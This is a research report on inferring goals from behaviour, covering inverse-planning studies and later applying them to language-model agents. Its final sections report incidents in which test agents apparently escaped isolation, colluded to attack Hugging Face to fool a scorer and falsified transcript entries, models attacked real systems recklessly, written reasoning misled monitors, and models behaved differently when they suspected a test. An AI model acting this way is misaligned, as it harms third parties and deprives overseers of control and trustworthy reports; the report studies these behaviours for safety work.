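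The AI researcher Paul Christiano had made a related argument in 2015, in *The easy goal inference problem is still hard*. He imagines an observer with unlimited computing power and a table of what a person would do after any sequence of experiences. The observer must find any reasonable approximation to what the person wants. Christiano called this the easy version because the observer already knows how the person would behave, but he considered it far from solved.

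His reason is that predictive accuracy, the usual test of a model, does not help here. A perfectly accurate model of a driver will also reproduce the driver's mistakes. To drive better than the person, a program must keep some parts of the behaviour and discard others, and only the model of error distinguishes them. Christiano doubted that describing how people depart from rational pursuit of their goals would be any easier than describing their behaviour completely.

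The difficulty therefore matters for an assistant that chooses the woman's lunch, but not for a monitor that needs to know only where she will eat, since every explanation consistent with the observations predicts that she will go to the doughnut shop. Christiano also accepted that simple error models work in narrow domains such as driving from one place to another, where people act almost rationally. He expected these models to fail for tasks like designing a city or running a company.

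The same ambiguity affects what counts as manipulation. If advertising changes what someone buys, an observer can conclude that the person wants the new products, or that the advertising has interfered with the person's planning. Armstrong and Mindermann point out that an assistant that tends to conclude that the person wants the products may have a reason to manipulate people into wanting things that are easy to supply.

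### Assumptions that restore an answer

The impossibility result assumes that the planner and the reward could be anything. It doesn't apply to the observers in earlier sections because their designers had already restricted both. Even the rule that β cannot be negative removes some of the ambiguity. Without that rule, in the corridor with a goal at each end, an agent that wants A and has a β of −1 steps west 88% of the time, exactly like an agent that wants B and has a β of 1, and an observer could not tell them apart however many steps it watched.

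A short list of goals can remove this ambiguity, even if the observer allows for perverse agents. On the open grid, an agent that wants A and has a β of −1 takes its first step east 4% of the time and in each of the other directions 32% of the time. No agent that wants B behaves like this, whether its β is 1 or −1, so an observer that watches for long enough can tell the four combinations of goal and β apart.

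Different assumptions rule out different explanations.

| Assumption | What it rules out | What can still go wrong |
|---|---|---|
| The agent chooses better actions more often than worse ones | An agent that works against its own reward | A lasting error looks like a preference |
| The goal is on a short list | Odd rewards, such as liking whatever one does | The true goal may be missing |
| The agent plans in the same way in similar tasks | A separate excuse for each task | An agent that always works against its reward still fits |
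| The observer knows the goal in some tasks | Planners that don't fit the behaviour in those tasks | The agent may err differently in other tasks |

Together, the last two assumptions can let an observer infer both how the woman chooses and what she normally prefers. Suppose the observer knows that she wants to go to the café on Friday because she has arranged to meet a friend there. If she goes, the only planner in the earlier table that fits both Friday and her other lunches is the one that picks what she prefers, so she must normally prefer doughnuts. If she goes to the doughnut shop instead, she either picks what she doesn't prefer or always has doughnuts. An observer that began with equal belief in every combination of planner and preference would then give only a one-in-three chance that she normally prefers doughnuts.

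Watching the agent in more environments helps only if the observer already knows how the agent plans. Rawat and Rust report that, for a known type of planner, two sufficiently different environments can determine the reward up to a constant. But an unknown planner may plan differently in every environment.

### Learning the planner from many tasks

Choosing a bias by hand is also risky, because the wrong choice can lead an observer to infer the wrong goal. *On the Feasibility of Learning, Rather than Assuming, Human Biases* (Shah, Gundotra and colleagues, 2019) describes a student who starts a paper a month early, expecting it to take two weeks, but misses the deadline because she underestimated the work. An observer that instead assumed a bias toward short-term pleasure might conclude that the student enjoys writing late at night, and delete the draft so that she can write it again.

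Shah and colleagues therefore tried to learn the planner from data. They used a neural network that takes a map and a reward and outputs a policy. Training can adjust the network to fit behaviour with known rewards, or hold the network fixed and adjust the rewards until its output matches the behaviour. They tested two versions:

- **Known rewards.** The network learned from 7,000 demonstrations whose rewards it was given, then inferred the rewards behind another 1,000.
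- **Near-optimal start.** The network first learned to imitate a perfect planner. Training then adjusted the network and the rewards together to fit 8,000 demonstrations with unknown rewards.

Both versions assume that the person plans in the same way on every map. The demonstrators were twelve simulated people on 14-by-14 grids. One planned perfectly, and five had biases: short-sightedness, too much or too little confidence about where a move would lead, and the naive and sophisticated responses to temptation. The other six were noisy versions of these six. The table shows the share of the maximum reward that a program earned by planning for the inferred reward. For comparison, the second column uses the same kind of network, trained to imitate a softmax agent. The last column replaces the network with an exact planning calculation that allows for little error.

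| Simulated person | Assumes softmax | Learned, known rewards | Learned, near-optimal start | Exact planning, little error allowed |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Average of all 12 | 79.7% | 89.5% | 86.4% | 71.9% |
| Perfect | 73.9% | 86.9% | 88.5% | 98.1% |
| Naive about temptation | 74.4% | 91.1% | 87.5% | 96.1% |
| Naive and noisy | 77.3% | 98.5% | 75.8% | 47.7% |
| Overconfident and noisy | 84.1% | 79.2% | 86.3% | 8.7% |

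Learning the planner worked better on average than assuming one. But exact planning did best for all six people who acted without noise, even though five of them were biased and it ignored their biases. For those five, the network's imprecision did more harm than the wrong assumption. Exact planning failed badly on some of the noisy people, and Shah and colleagues did not test an exact planner designed for noise, which would be the natural comparison.

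Without the near-optimal start, the program earned only 2.6% of the maximum reward. Yet this version predicted behaviour best. When the researchers moved the walls, it predicted 72% of the perfect planner's moves, against 64% for the version with the near-optimal start. As we would expect from Christiano's argument, the inferred rewards worked well in combination with the network but were almost useless by themselves.

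### Errors that persist

Laidlaw and Dragan (2022), in *The Boltzmann Policy Distribution*, change the softmax rule instead of replacing it. Because the ordinary rule treats mistakes as independent, an observer using it still expects someone who has taken the longer route to work four days running to take the shorter one on the fifth. Laidlaw and Dragan apply the exponential to whole policies:

$$P(\pi) \propto \exp(\beta\, J(\pi))$$

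where *J(π)* is the total reward the agent can expect from following policy π. The observer treats this as a prior over policies and updates it after every action. A habit that wastes a lot of reward is improbable at first, but once the observer has seen it, the observer expects it to continue.

In a simplified version of the lunch example, the woman has a habit of going to one of the two places and follows it on 90% of days. Her favourite is worth 2 more than the alternative, β is 1, and the observer weighs each habit by its average daily value. An observer who knows that she prefers the café gives a 23% chance that she will have doughnuts on the first day. This rises to 62% after one doughnut lunch and 90% after four. Under the ordinary softmax rule, the chance stays at 12% throughout.

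The same change protects an observer inferring her preference from false certainty. After four doughnut lunches, an ordinary softmax observer that began at 50% is 99.97% sure that she prefers doughnuts. The observer that allows for habits is 83% sure, and more doughnut lunches will not raise that figure because they only confirm the habit. It has to see her in a different situation to learn more.

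Laidlaw and Dragan tested prediction, not goal inference, on recordings of people playing Overcooked, a game in which two players cook and deliver soup together. The ordinary softmax rule predicted the players' actions no better than chance in any of three kitchens. The new model did nearly as well as a network trained on recordings of other people in the same kitchen, although it had used no human data before play began. Most recorded actions were "stay", which makes the comparison less clear. With those removed, the softmax rule improved but was still less accurate than the new model.

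The method needs a model of the environment and, in these tests, a known reward. Laidlaw and Dragan expect the better predictions to improve reward inference too, but leave that to future work.

### Learning how people pursue each goal

*GRAIL*, by Elhadad and colleagues, drops the planner. For each candidate goal, it trains a policy to imitate recordings of agents pursuing that goal. Given part of a new trajectory, it measures how far the observed actions are from those each policy would take, and chooses the goal whose policy is closest. These distances rank the goals but don't give calibrated probabilities.

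They illustrate the advantage with an example in which a person leaves home for either a grocery to the north-east or a workplace to the south-east. The person can reach the grocery equally quickly by going north first or east first, but on grocery trips always goes north first, through a park. If the person sets off east, an observer that considers only distance cannot tell which destination they have in mind, but one that has learned the habit infers the workplace.

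The main test of bias recreated this situation on a 9-by-9 grid, with ten demonstrations per goal. It used the *F1 score*, which combines the share of cases assigned to a goal that are correct with the share of that goal's cases that the method finds. A perfect score is 1. After seeing 20% to 40% of each trajectory, every version of GRAIL scored 1, while a method that had learned action values by trial and error scored between 0.3 and 0.5. Elhadad and colleagues' reported gain of more than 0.5 comes from this comparison.

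We can infer little about real habits from that gain. The simulated agent always went north first for one goal and east first for the other, so its first move revealed its goal. An exact softmax observer would also have identified the goal when the agent went north first, because north leads away from the other goal. The rival's low score is therefore probably due to poor action values as well as the bias.

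Other tests gave smaller gains. When the agent made pointless turns before every move and there were six candidate goals, the simplest version of GRAIL scored 0.84 after seeing 30% of the trajectory, and the rival method scored 0.57. With perfect agents and only two goals, the rival method scored slightly higher. GRAIL's simplest version took about 5 seconds per goal to train, compared with 300 for the rival method.

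GRAIL avoids the impossibility result because every demonstration is labelled with its goal. This is the same known-goal assumption, applied to every goal on the list.

### A new agent or a new task

Habits learned from one person can mislead an observer about another person's goal. Suppose a Bayesian observer has learned from the park-lover that people start east on 5% of trips to the grocery and 95% of trips to work. A neighbour who dislikes the park sets off east to buy groceries. If the observer began with equal belief in the two goals, it is now 95% sure that the neighbour is going to work, while an observer that considered only distance would have stayed near 50%. GRAIL would need new demonstrations from the neighbour, as it does for every goal added to its list. Elhadad and colleagues did not test GRAIL in changed surroundings.

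Shah and colleagues' network can be used on maps it has not seen, as long as the same kind of person is acting. They acknowledge that people probably have different biases in different tasks, so a planner learned from someone's driving may be wrong about how that person manages money. They trained a separate network for each simulated bias, so they did not test what happens when the bias changes.

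Laidlaw and Dragan's model starts afresh with each person, and it adapted to the Overcooked players within a game of about three minutes. It has to be recomputed for each new kitchen, but this requires no new recordings. The model still starts from the assumption that people are probably close to optimal, so it will be slow to recognise someone whose habits are very wasteful.

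## Can intent be inferred this way from the behaviour of AI agents?

Most of the agents so far have been people or simulations of people. An AI agent built on a language model repeatedly reads a description of its situation, usually writes out some reasoning, and outputs an action, such as a move or a command. An observer can apply Bayes' rule to these actions just as it would to a person's. But the result means little unless the softmax rule roughly describes how the agent chooses and the agent has a goal that organises its behaviour.

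### Does training produce softmax choices?

One common training method would produce a softmax exactly if it worked perfectly. Developers first train a language model to predict text, then train it further to earn reward, such as high ratings from people. Many add a penalty for drifting away from the starting model, and call this *KL-regularised* training because they measure the drift by the Kullback-Leibler divergence. For a given prompt, let $\pi_0(y)$ be the probability that the starting model gives response *y*, *r(y)* the reward for that response and λ the strength of the penalty. Training looks for the probabilities π that maximise the average reward minus λ times the drift. This is Ortega and Braun's trade-off between gain and effort, with the starting model as the default and λ in place of 1/β, so it has the same solution:

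$$\pi(y) \propto \pi_0(y)\,\exp\big(r(y)/\lambda\big)$$

The trained model follows a softmax with β = 1/λ, weighted by the starting model.

An observer that ignores the weighting can infer the opposite of the true preference. Suppose the starting model answers a bilingual user in English 90% of the time and in French 10%, French earns 1 more in reward, and λ is 1. After perfect training, the model answers in French 23% of the time. An ordinary softmax observer with β at 1 would conclude that English is worth 1.2 more. An observer that knows the starting model can correct this. Training has multiplied the probability of French by 2.3 and that of English by 0.85. The logarithm of the ratio of these factors is 1, the true difference in reward.

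Even perfect training wouldn't make a deployed agent follow a softmax over how well each action serves its current goal. The reward in the formula is the score that developers gave to whole responses during training. If a user asks the agent to find a cheap flight, the formula bases each response's probability on the score it would have received in training, which may have little to do with the price of the flight. Real training also stops before reaching the optimum and covers only a sample of prompts.

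The random choice at the end works differently too. A language model writes one *token* (a word or part of a word) at a time. Developers control the randomness with a *temperature* *T*, by taking each possible next token's probability to the power 1/*T* and rescaling the results to sum to 1. Lowering the temperature looks like raising β, but it acts on each token rather than on whole responses. Suppose the starting model finds three responses equally likely, and the trained model gives 40% to the best one, which begins with "left", and 30% to each of the other two, which begin with "right". Doubling β would raise the best response to 47%. Halving the temperature would lower it to 31%, because "right" is the more likely first word, at 60%, and would become more likely still.

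Copies of a model share the same weights, so a prompt that misleads one copy will probably mislead many. If a hundred copies make the same mistake for the same reason, an observer who assumes softmax noise will treat these as a hundred independent errors.

### Is there a goal to infer?

The posterior over goals sums to one even if the observed system has no goal. Orseau, McGill and Legg (2018), in *Agents and Devices*, therefore also consider explanations without goals. They describe a *device* directly by its outputs for each input, and an *agent* by the function it optimises. This gives Dennett's physical and intentional stances a mathematical form, and Bayes' rule then gives the probability that a system is one or the other. They illustrate the method with the trajectories of an object on a small grid.

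On the open grid, suppose an object is equally likely to be an agent that wants A, with β at 1, or a device that moves east 91% of the time and in each other direction 3% of the time. It steps east. The device was more likely to do this, so the probability that the object is an agent falls to 44%. A barrier then drops onto the square directly ahead. An agent that wants A would start around it to the north or south with a probability of 40% each. If the object goes north, the probability that it is an agent rises to 91%. If it bumps into the barrier, the probability falls to 11%.

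The answer depends on which devices the observer considers. The detour would be just as likely from a device that moves east and sidesteps obstacles as from the agent. Orseau and colleagues accept this dependence and call the probability subjective.

MacDermott and colleagues (2024), in *Measuring Goal-Directedness*, measure instead how well a goal predicts what an agent does. They start with a utility function *U*, which scores outcomes. For every level of expected utility that an agent could attain, they find the most random policy that attains it. With a single decision, these policies are the softmax rules for *U* at every β, including negative ones. The *maximum-entropy goal-directedness* of a policy π is the predictive accuracy of the best of them, compared with guessing at random among the |*A*| actions:

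$$\text{MEG}_U(\pi) = \max_p\; \mathbb{E}_\pi\Big[\sum_t \Big(\log p(a_t \mid s_t) - \log \tfrac{1}{|A|}\Big)\Big]$$

Here *p* ranges over that set of most-random policies. On the first step of the open grid, an agent that moves at random scores 0 for any goal, and one that always steps east scores log 4, or 1.39, for goal A. A softmax agent with β = 1 whose goal is A scores 0.47 for A. The same kind of agent with goal B scores 0.33 for B but only 0.09 for A.

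Because β can be negative, an agent that reliably avoids A also gets a high score for A. The score therefore indicates whether A matters to the agent's behaviour, but not whether the agent seeks or avoids it. The measure also can't distinguish an agent that pursues a goal clumsily from one that hardly has a goal, since both are hard to predict.

Rajcic and Søgaard (2025), in *Goal-Directedness is in the Eye of the Beholder*, find conceptual and technical problems in this definition and conclude that nobody can measure goal-directedness objectively. They see similar difficulties in attempts to find goals inside a model, and propose simulating how goal-directed behaviour emerges in multi-agent systems. An observer inferring intent can accept much of this criticism, because the observer needs a goal that predicts the agent's behaviour better than a simple device would, including in changed surroundings.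 That comparison makes sense even if the observer partly chooses the candidate goals.

### A language model on a grid

Arghal, Chen and colleagues (2026), in *A Behavioural and Representational Evaluation of Goal-Directedness in Language Model Agents*, tested a language model on a task much like this report's running example. They gave GPT-OSS-20B a text map of a grid and asked it to walk to a goal square, one move at a time. The model walked ten times on each of 300 grids, which were 7 to 15 squares wide and ranged from open floor to mazes. The researchers estimated its action probabilities by counting moves over these walks, because the randomness an observer sees comes mostly from the model's reasoning. Once it has finished reasoning, the model gives almost all its probability to a single action.

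The model clearly headed for the goal, but its errors don't fit a softmax with a fixed β. On the smallest grids, 97% of its moves lay on a shortest path, compared with 79% on the largest. It made no mistakes on open floor and chose correctly 67% of the time in mazes. A step in the wrong direction wastes two moves on a grid of any size, so a fixed β predicts about the same error rate on large grids as on small ones. If exactly one of the four moves is right and each of the others is worse by 2, the best-fitting β would have to fall from about 2.3 on the smallest grids to 1.2 on the largest. The model seems to err more where planning is harder, even when a mistake wastes no fewer moves.

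Rotating or reflecting the map made no significant difference, nor did swapping the start and the goal. This rules out a simple habit such as favouring one direction. However, an unneeded key did affect the model. When a locked door stood in the way, the model always fetched the key and reached the goal. When the researchers removed the door but left the key, the model still picked up the key on 17% of its walks, and 75% of its wrong moves were towards it. The researchers suspect the model learned from its training text to associate keys with progress in games.

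An observer with "get the key" on its list of goals would count each of those moves as evidence that getting the key was one of the model's goals, whereas an observer with only the goal square on its list would treat them as unrelated slips. Neither description is obviously right, because the moves alone fit both a lasting error that pulls the model towards keys and a weak second goal.

### Looking inside the agent

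An agent can also make a wrong move because it is mistaken about the map. To check for this, Arghal and colleagues trained *probes*, small networks that read information out of a model's internal activity. Their better probe identified the contents of about 70% of squares and located the goal to within two squares on average, even on the largest grids. The researchers then worked out the best moves on the map the probe recovered. On average, 58% of the moves that were wrong on the real grid were right on the recovered map.

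This is the inference about the student and the food trucks with extra evidence, since the observer reads the agent's beliefs from inside the model instead of guessing them from its path. The 58% overstates how many errors false beliefs explain, because a move can be right on an inaccurate map by luck, and on an open map two of the four moves are usually good. The evidence is strongest on grids with few walls, where the figure reached 88%, and weak in mazes, where it was 37%. Overall, the recovered map also predicted the model's moves slightly worse than the real map did, perhaps because the probe blurred the positions of the agent and the goal.

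In October, Okcu, Wang and colleagues went further with the same model in *The Belief-Action Gap in Language Model Agents* (2026). They recorded 3,194 decisions on a single 9-by-9 grid with a key and a locked door, and fitted a softmax to the model's choices. For each square the model could step to, they calculated a value as a weighted sum of features from the model's internal activity, and chose the weights that made the observed moves most probable. With β at 1, the fitted rule correctly predicted 45% of moves it hadn't seen. When the researchers made the model answer without reasoning first, the rule predicted 29%. Guessing among the four moves would get 25%.

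This is poor performance for a rule fitted to one agent on one map. Some of the shortfall is unavoidable, since the model's choices are partly random. The rule could also be too simple, as it looks only at the next square and adds up features without accounting for how they interact. But the same method did substantially better when the researchers fitted it to a perfect planner's moves, so the features contained much of the information needed to choose well.

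Okcu and colleagues then measured the *belief-action gap*. They took the beliefs their probes recovered and the values from the softmax fit, and calculated how much expected value the model gave up by not taking the best action given those beliefs:

$$R = \max_{a'} \mathbb{E}_{s}\big[g(s,a')\big] - \mathbb{E}_{s}\big[g(s,a)\big]$$

*g(s,a)* is the fitted value of the square that action *a* leads to from state *s*, and the averages run over the states the model might believe it is in. Reasoning reduced the gap from 0.47 to 0.27, yet the probes located the model's own position exactly only 13% of the time after reasoning, down from 35%. The moves became more consistent with the beliefs and values, but there was no sign that the model represented the grid more accurately. The size of the improvement is uncertain because the researchers fitted separate values before and after reasoning, and those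 values predicted fewer than half of the moves.

Sometimes the model's actions contradicted what it reported. In three cases the researchers describe, it walked into a wall after correctly answering that the way was blocked. An observer that infers beliefs from actions would conclude that the model believed the way was open.

The reasoning text strongly influenced the choice. The researchers took a prompt from one decision and added part of the reasoning from another decision that had led to a different move. The model assigned a probability of 60% to 67% to the move that matched the added reasoning, and 13% to 17% to the move it had originally made. When the researchers inserted a sentence saying that the second-favourite move was correct, the model switched to it every time when its confidence had been below 70%, and 62.5% of the time even when its confidence had been at least 95%. By contrast,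 most of their edits to the model's internal activity had little effect, so information that a probe can read doesn't necessarily determine the action.

### Auditing a language model's reward

The candidate goals on a grid are squares. For a model that writes text, an auditor may want to infer the whole reward function that its training instilled. Bou, Patel and colleagues (2026), in *The Alignment Auditor*, use Bayesian inverse reinforcement learning to do this, and keep a probability distribution over possible rewards where earlier methods had reported one best guess. The audit has three stages:

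1. The auditor collects evidence in rounds and checks whether the distribution narrows each time.
2. It uses the uncertainty that remains to look for *shortcuts*, meaning superficial features that the inferred reward relies on, and to flag prompts too unlike the evidence for the reward to be trusted there.
3. It trains a model on the inferred reward, using the standard method of reinforcement learning from human feedback, and compares the result with training on the original reward.

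Suppose the auditor can't tell whether a model avoids insults or swear words. If every insult in the evidence contains a swear word, more examples of the same kind won't help. The distribution will narrow only when the auditor finds prompts that separate the two, such as ones that invite an insult without swear words.

Bou and colleagues tested the method on a language model trained to write less toxic text, and then on preferences for helpful answers. In the toxicity test, training on the inferred reward progressed much like training on the original reward and reduced toxicity by a comparable amount. Training on the inferred reward is a stronger check than using it to predict the model's replies, because a reward can predict behaviour well and still be useless as a target for optimisation, as Shah and colleagues found with their learned planners.

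Passing the test doesn't establish that the audited model pursues the inferred reward. A reward that only penalised swear words might also pass, if most of the toxic text in the test contained them. A narrow distribution doesn't show that the answer is right either, since the observer of the doughnut lunches also became nearly certain. The comparison in the third stage also needs a known original reward. The researchers had one, but an auditor looking for an objective that nobody intended would not have one.

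### Why did the agents attack Hugging Face?

In July 2026, AI agents that OpenAI was testing on cybersecurity tasks attacked Hugging Face, a platform for sharing AI models. About 1,200 agents that were supposed to be isolated had found a way to exchange messages, and about 700 of them joined the attack. METR, an organisation that evaluates AI systems, examined their motives in *Brief independent investigation of agents' behavior, reasoning and collaboration* (2026). It had more than 70,000 messages and files and about 1,300 transcripts, which included the agents' written reasoning.

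METR concluded that the agents mainly wanted to find out how the automatic scorer worked, although the obvious explanation is that they wanted to steal the answers to their tasks. The order of events supports METR's conclusion. Within hours of starting to exchange messages, the agents had worked out how to produce the required answers themselves, so they had little reason to steal them. But they thought the scorer would also read their transcripts and reject any answer obtained in an unintended way. Many had tasks that were impossible to solve as intended, and they were looking for a way to fool this check.

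As far as METR could tell, the check did not exist, and the agents could have passed by submitting the answers they already had. An observer that assumed they knew the scoring rules would badly misjudge their intent. If an agent that wants to pass, and knows it can, submits its answer 99 times in 100, this observer would take carrying on as strong evidence that the agent wants something else, such as to do damage. An observer that allowed for the agents' false belief that the check existed would expect an agent that wants to pass to carry on.

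Some agents took part in experiments that could make them fail their own tasks but would produce information for the others. Their participation is weaker evidence that they cared about the group than it may seem, because some of these agents thought the scorer would disqualify them anyway for having an improperly obtained answer in their transcripts. They therefore had less to lose than an observer might assume.

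The 700 agents also provided fewer than 700 independent pieces of evidence, because one agent assigned work to many others, which passed tasks on in turn. Of 30 agents that METR picked at random, nine had at some point received an assignment traceable to that one agent.

The record was not fully reliable. In about 7% of the transcripts that METR evaluated, agents made some entries show a different command from the one that ran. METR saw this only on a small scale, but it is a worse problem than the errors of the camera that records east as north one time in ten, because the agents chose which entries to falsify. The transcripts were also so long that METR had to rely for much of the reading on AI agents, which it describes as often unreliable.

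### False belief or recklessness?

Models built by Anthropic acted against real organisations' systems during cybersecurity exercises in 2026. They had been told they had no internet access, but a configuration error had given it to them. The models often wrote that everything they could reach was simulated. In July, Anthropic concluded from this that they had attacked real targets because they believed the targets were part of the exercise. In September, it withdrew that conclusion in *An alignment assessment of recent cybersecurity incidents* (Anthropic, 2026), saying it should not have made such strong claims about the models' beliefs based on what they wrote.

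A false belief and recklessness can each explain the same action. An agent may attack a target because it is sure the target is fake, or because it doesn't much care whether it is real. The two explanations predict different behaviour when the evidence changes, so Anthropic went back to particular points in the transcripts, edited what the model had just seen, and reran it many times.

| Model | Change to the transcript | Reruns in which the model went ahead |
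|---|---|---|
| Claude Mythos 5 | None | about 45% |
| Claude Mythos 5 | More signs that the system was real | about 45% |
| Claude Mythos 5 | Plain statement that the system was real | 0% |
| Claude Opus 4.7 | None | 69% |
| Claude Opus 4.7 | Record showing that the company was real | 67% |
| Claude Opus 4.7 | Notice on the system that access was not permitted | 23% |
| Claude Opus 4.7 | Instruction that access was prohibited | 0% |

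When given extra signs that the target was real, Mythos 5 said that it might be real in 88% of reruns, up from about 11%, but it went ahead just as often. This suggests that a false belief doesn't fully explain its behaviour. Telling it plainly that the target was real stopped it from taking its original route, although in 22% of those reruns it looked for a simulated target instead. It seems to have cared whether the target was real, but to have needed far too much proof before it would stop. An agent that thinks there is a 10% chance of harming real people and carries on is reckless, even if its estimate is honest.

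Opus 4.7 had a different false belief. It wrote that it had reached a real company's website, but took this to be part of the exercise because the company's name was nearly the same as the fictional target's. Evidence about permission therefore made a difference, but evidence that the company was real did not. Four runs of this test all involved mistaking the same company for the target, so they share one misunderstanding.

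Anthropic also found that Mythos 5 read the evidence in a biased way. Separate copies of the model, shown each piece of evidence on its own, judged that 79% of it probably came from a real system, whereas Mythos 5 had labelled only 1% as real during the incident. Part of this difference is reasonable, because the copies had not been told that there was no internet access, and a strong prior should affect how an agent reads ambiguous signs. But a prior should also weaken as contrary evidence builds up, and the opposite happened. When Anthropic paused the transcript and asked whether the model's actions might affect real systems, the model acknowledged that they might in up to 88% of its answers shortly after committing to its plan, but in only about 15% within about 200 further actions.

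Once the model had started on a course of action, its own earlier steps made it more likely to continue. A reminder of which systems it was allowed to touch stopped it 90% of the time if the reminder came immediately before the next step, but only 40% if three of the model's own turns came in between. This dependence on earlier steps badly violates the independence assumption. An observer that counted each of several hundred steps as a new decision to do harm would be nearly certain that the model had a harmful goal, even though a few early decisions account for much of what followed.

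Asking the model was not a reliable substitute. It acknowledged possible harm in 13% of answers to an ordinary question and in 27% when told that its answer was a private note. When it admitted a small chance of harm and Anthropic asked why it was continuing, it usually withdrew the admission (56%) and seldom stopped or did less (7%). The written reasoning could also mislead an automatic monitor. One that Anthropic later tried on the transcripts would have missed the Mythos 5 incident because the reasoning led it to conclude that nothing real was at stake.

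These experiments are better evidence than the model's own explanations, but they start from transcripts in which it had often already begun to misbehave, and other language models graded most of the results. A second investigation into a separate incident supports the same conclusion. In *Alignment Investigation of Mythos 5's behaviour*, Järviniemi, Souly and colleagues (2026) recreated a test that the UK government's AI Security Institute (AISI) had run. They found that Mythos 5 often attacked even in situations where, if asked directly, it said that attacking would harm real people. They found similar results in models from other companies.

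### When the agent suspects a test

Much of the evidence about AI agents' goals comes from tests, and the agents increasingly notice that they are being tested. AISI's *How AI systems are becoming harder to monitor* (2026) warns that several properties that make AI systems possible to monitor are weakening. In 96% of episodes in one pre-release test, Claude Mythos 5.2 considered whether it was being evaluated, according to a Chinese news report, 凤凰网's *AI学会"心算"还能躲监控？* (2026).

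If a model suspects that it is being tested, different goals can produce the same behaviour. Suppose an auditor thinks there is a 5% chance that a model has a harmful goal. A harmless model behaves well in 99% of test episodes. A harmful one behaves well in 99% of episodes when it suspects a test, but in only 60% when it doesn't. If the harmful model never suspects a test, about eight good episodes in a row reduce the auditor's estimate of the chance of a harmful goal to 0.1%. If it suspects a test 96% of the time, the same reduction takes about 250. Both figures assume that the episodes are independent.

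This calculation is pessimistic, because a model that considers whether it is in a test may decide that it isn't, or behave the same either way. Measuring how suspicion of a test changes a model's behaviour is harder than counting how often the suspicion occurs. Anthropic used tools that read Mythos 5.2's internal activity and found that awareness of being tested shaped a substantive choice in 43% of its audit transcripts. The pseudonymous author cheema (2026) objects in *Anthropic should measure the effect of evaluation awareness* that the company gave almost no estimate of how the behaviour changed, or in which direction. When two earlier Claude models made no spontaneous attempt to sabotage safety research in AISI's tests, AISI could not rule out that they had behaved differently because they knew they were being evaluated.

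Bad behaviour in a test is harder to dismiss than good behaviour. A model that hides a harmful goal from its testers would behave better when it suspects a test, so suspicion can't explain why it misbehaves. The model might still do things in what it thinks is a simulation that it would never do in reality, as a person does in a video game. Järviniemi and colleagues nevertheless recommend treating such behaviour as important evidence, even when the model's reasoning mentions a simulation, because the reasons Mythos 5 gave for thinking it was in one were often invalid.

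Anthropic ran into both problems when it tested newer models in a simulated version of the Mythos 5 incident. Claude Opus 5 and Claude Mythos 5.1 took harmful actions in roughly 30% of runs, compared with 80% for Mythos 5, and did so only after writing that the environment was simulated. They were right this time, so the test can't show what they would have done if they had mistaken a real environment for a simulation.
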